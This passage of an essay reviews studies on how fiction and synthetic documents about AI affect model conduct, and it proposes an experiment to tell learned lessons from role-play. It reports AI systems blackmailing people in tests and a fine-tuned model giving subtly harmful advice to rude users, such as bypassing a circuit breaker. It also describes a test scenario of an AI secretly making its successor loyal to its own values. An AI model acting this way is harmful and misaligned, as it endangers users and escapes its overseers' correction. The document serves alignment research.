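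This is reasonable evidence that the gap in safety training mattered, but weaker evidence that science fiction did. Good stories could improve a model's conduct even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem, just as exercise can help a bad back that came from a car accident. The comparison model also got no extra fiction. A better comparison would have given it the same amount of fiction on an unrelated subject, such as gardening. The most direct test would be to pretrain a Claude model without stories about dangerous machines, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report doing this.

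Much of the press coverage, such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), focused on fiction. In the statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic more broadly blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would also include news reports and essays by people who worry about AI. The Next Web calls the explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete, and notes that the researchers had given the models both a motive and the means for blackmail.

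### Reasons and refusals

The first set of stories came from a prompt that only asked for fiction about an AI that followed the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues then generated about 12,000 more, with narration that explains why the AI acts as it does. An AI might set a boundary with a difficult user or deal calmly with its own mistake, while the narrator describes what it is thinking. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations. When the researchers added them to documents about the constitution, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

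The Next Web reports that the fictional AIs faced the same kinds of scenes as the models in the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues say the kinds of scenes were different. This matters because a model that had read hundreds of stories about AIs declining to blackmail someone could pass the test by imitating the stories.

The researchers also tried training on scenes like the test, using about 10,000 transcripts instead of fiction. In each transcript, an assistant had a tempting chance to misbehave and didn't take it. This had little effect, but the transcripts worked much better when the assistant also discussed its values. To get answers that included this discussion, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully about its role, then removed this instruction before training on the answers.

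| What the model trained on | Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons | Three scenarios | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | Three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | Three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | Three scenarios | 22% | 19% |
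| Stories and documents about the constitution | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row comes from a different test, so it can't show whether fiction works better or worse than refusals with reasons. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories rather than the documents.

The most surprising result came from conversations in which a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to let software defend a power grid with less human approval, and Claude only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. But the advice had to be good. The training achieved almost nothing without a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

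Reasons therefore seem to matter a great deal in transcripts. Their importance in stories is less clear, because the researchers didn't compare their 12,000 stories with versions without the narrator's explanations. They are unsure which features the stories need, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

They mention other limits too. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so they can't be sure that other companies would get the same results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests of misbehaviour, but they say this doesn't guarantee it would behave well elsewhere. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

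### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

Researchers outside Anthropic had already tested more directly whether text about AI affects a model's conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. At 6.9 billion parameters, the models are much smaller than current assistants. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text, including science fiction about machines like HAL. For two others, they added millions of invented documents, including articles, textbook chapters and plot summaries. One model's documents described AIs that behaved well under pressure, and the other's described AIs that behaved badly.

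In each test question, the researchers told the model it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered one good and one bad course of action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written the extra documents to match some of the questions but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
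|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence so far for the worry about HAL. A model trained on little text about AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. But choosing at random would score 50%, and the ordinary model scored close to that. Discussion of AI may have made the ordinary model worse, or it may only have made the model's predictions of what an AI would do less certain. The 51% in the third row is ambiguous for the same reason.

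The effect of the good documents is much larger and harder to dismiss, since it extends to questions the documents didn't cover. It also persisted after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on documents about bad AIs ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad conduct more easily if a model has already learned to represent it. If so, stories about evil machines may do less lasting harm than Anthropic suggests.

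Tice and colleagues also tried two kinds of fiction. They added friendly AIs to old novels, such as a happy and steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*, and they wrote nearly 29,000 new stories about an invented being that follows good principles. Both kinds helped much less than the invented documents, which had the advantage of resembling the test. The researchers think that too much of a long story is about scenery and other characters, and that their small models may have been unable to apply a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

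This doesn't necessarily contradict Kutasov and colleagues, whose models were more capable and whose stories described the AI's own thinking. A story about a companion on Huck's raft gives a model little practice in predicting how an AI makes decisions. Together, the two studies suggest that fiction can help, but not because it is fiction.

Most portrayals of AI that models learn from, including *2001*, were not added to training sets on purpose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that most examples of real chatbots show them being helpful, while discussions of future superintelligent AI concentrate on how it might go wrong. A more capable model might therefore come to see itself as the kind of AI in those discussions.

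### The adviser who takes revenge

Stories about people can also affect how an AI assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16% of test conversations with rude users. In one, it told a user to bypass a circuit breaker. It never gave such advice when the user stayed polite, and a model trained only on the harmless stories gave it to fewer than 1% of rude users.

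The model started behaving like the adviser in these stories, whereas a person who read them might decide to be polite to advisers, or to get a second opinion after losing their temper. This is close to the worry about HAL, although the adviser is human and the stories have no clear plot.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which someone helps with spreadsheets and never complains, but the narrator hints that they dislike the work. For example, their fingers might stop over the keyboard when a colleague asks about a formula. When the model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories that hinted at enjoyment. The model had picked up an attitude that no character stated and applied it to its own choices.

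The model showed a character's habit much more often when that character was helpful. The researchers trained it on a mix of stories about helpful people who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and stories about dismissive people who start talking about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The model showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive character's habit more often than the helpful one's. So it had learned both habits and connected each with a type of person.

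University logos in stories affected the views GPT-4.1 learned from them. The model was trained on stories about moral philosophy in which some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive now. When the first group had objects with the logos of prestigious universities like Yale and the second had objects from less prestigious ones, the model favoured future generations in 55% of its written answers. When the researchers assigned the universities at random, it did so in 28%. Its view depended partly on who had made the argument, which is a poor way to learn from a debate, though people do it too. A second test, about choosing between charities, was less clear because even the stories with random universities raised the share of choices favouring future generations from 16% to 69%.

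These stories were artificial, and the models trained on little else while learning from them. When the researchers mixed stories with other text in proportions closer to real pretraining, the habits transferred much less in some experiments. The results don't show that training on a novel like *Pride and Prejudice* would make an assistant pick up Darcy's rudeness.

### A lesson or a part to play?

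Claude's conduct may have improved because it learned a lesson, for example that blackmail is wrong when it uses a person's secrets to take away their choice. Or Claude may have learned a role, that of the calm and honest AI in this kind of scene. A model that had learned the lesson should apply it whatever name the model is given, and should be able to learn it from a story in which the AI does wrong, whereas a model that had learned a role would need a good character to copy.

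The effect of the name Claude and the influence of helpful characters in *Story Imprinting* both support the second reading. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An actor might answer the two questions differently, but someone who had taken a lesson to heart would have no reason to do so.

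The best evidence for the first reading is that training on responses that gave reasons worked much better than training on refusals alone, and that training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's own conduct. But an assistant also reveals more of its character by explaining its values than by just refusing. A model could learn from the explanations or the advice that Claude is thoughtful, and then act as a thoughtful character would.

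Learning to play a character and learning a lesson may also be more alike than they seem. People sometimes decide what to do by asking what someone they admire would do, and learning to play an admirable character includes learning the character's reasons. But a part is less dependable than a lesson, because another prompt can replace it.

A model can also learn to play a part that was absent from its pretraining data. The Persona Selection Model is a theory that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Story Imprinting* raises a difficulty for this theory, because pretraining data probably contains few characters who start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something. Training seems able to add a new habit to a type of character as well as to select one.

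Whichever reading is right, a small change in later training may override what the model learned. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method similar to Anthropic's, using documents about an invented world instead of stories. The models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. In later tests where the policies gave different answers, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the training examples to favour the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%.

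The altered model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, much as Dishaw's hedge fund manager can explain why his plan is wrong. Baines and colleagues also trained models on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the other two raised how often their largest model followed them from 19% to 53%, which is still far from reliable. The researchers caution that AI companies may use better versions of the method than those they could reconstruct from published work.

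### An experiment to separate the two readings

An invented danger would be a better subject for such an experiment than blackmail, because every model's training data already includes the arguments against blackmail. Suppose a researcher writes several thousand stories about a ferry manager on an island where wet ropes attract a sea monster. Ropes take a day to dry, so boats usually stay in harbour the day after a trip. In one set of stories, the manager turns down a large fare because the ropes are wet, and explains the decision. In a second set, the manager takes the money and the passengers drown. A third set describes ordinary life on the island and doesn't mention the monster.

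The researcher trains one copy of a model on each set and puts each copy in charge of the ferries. A merchant offers a large fare for a boat that stayed in harbour yesterday but has borrowed wet ropes from another boat. A model that had only copied the careful manager's habit would send the boat because it has had its day in harbour, while a model that understood the reason for the habit would refuse.

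The second set of stories, the cautionary tales, would show whether the model learns the lesson or imitates the manager. Suppose the copy trained on ordinary island life accepts the fare 90% of the time. If the copies trained on the careful manager and the careless manager both accept it about 20% of the time, the model has learned the lesson from a bad example as well as from a good one. If the copy trained on the careless manager still accepts it 90% of the time but can explain exactly what the monster will do, it has learned about the danger without learning to avoid it, probably because it is imitating the manager.

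The careless manager would have to be friendly and helpful in every other way. Otherwise he might have little effect on the model because he doesn't resemble an assistant, just as the dismissive people with their crows had little effect. The researcher should also repeat the test with the model under a different name, and train several copies on each set of stories so that one unusual run doesn't decide the result.

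None of these studies made this comparison. The stories about advisers who take revenge come closest, and the model did copy the wrongdoer in that case. But those stories have so little plot that they contain hardly any warning the model could have missed.
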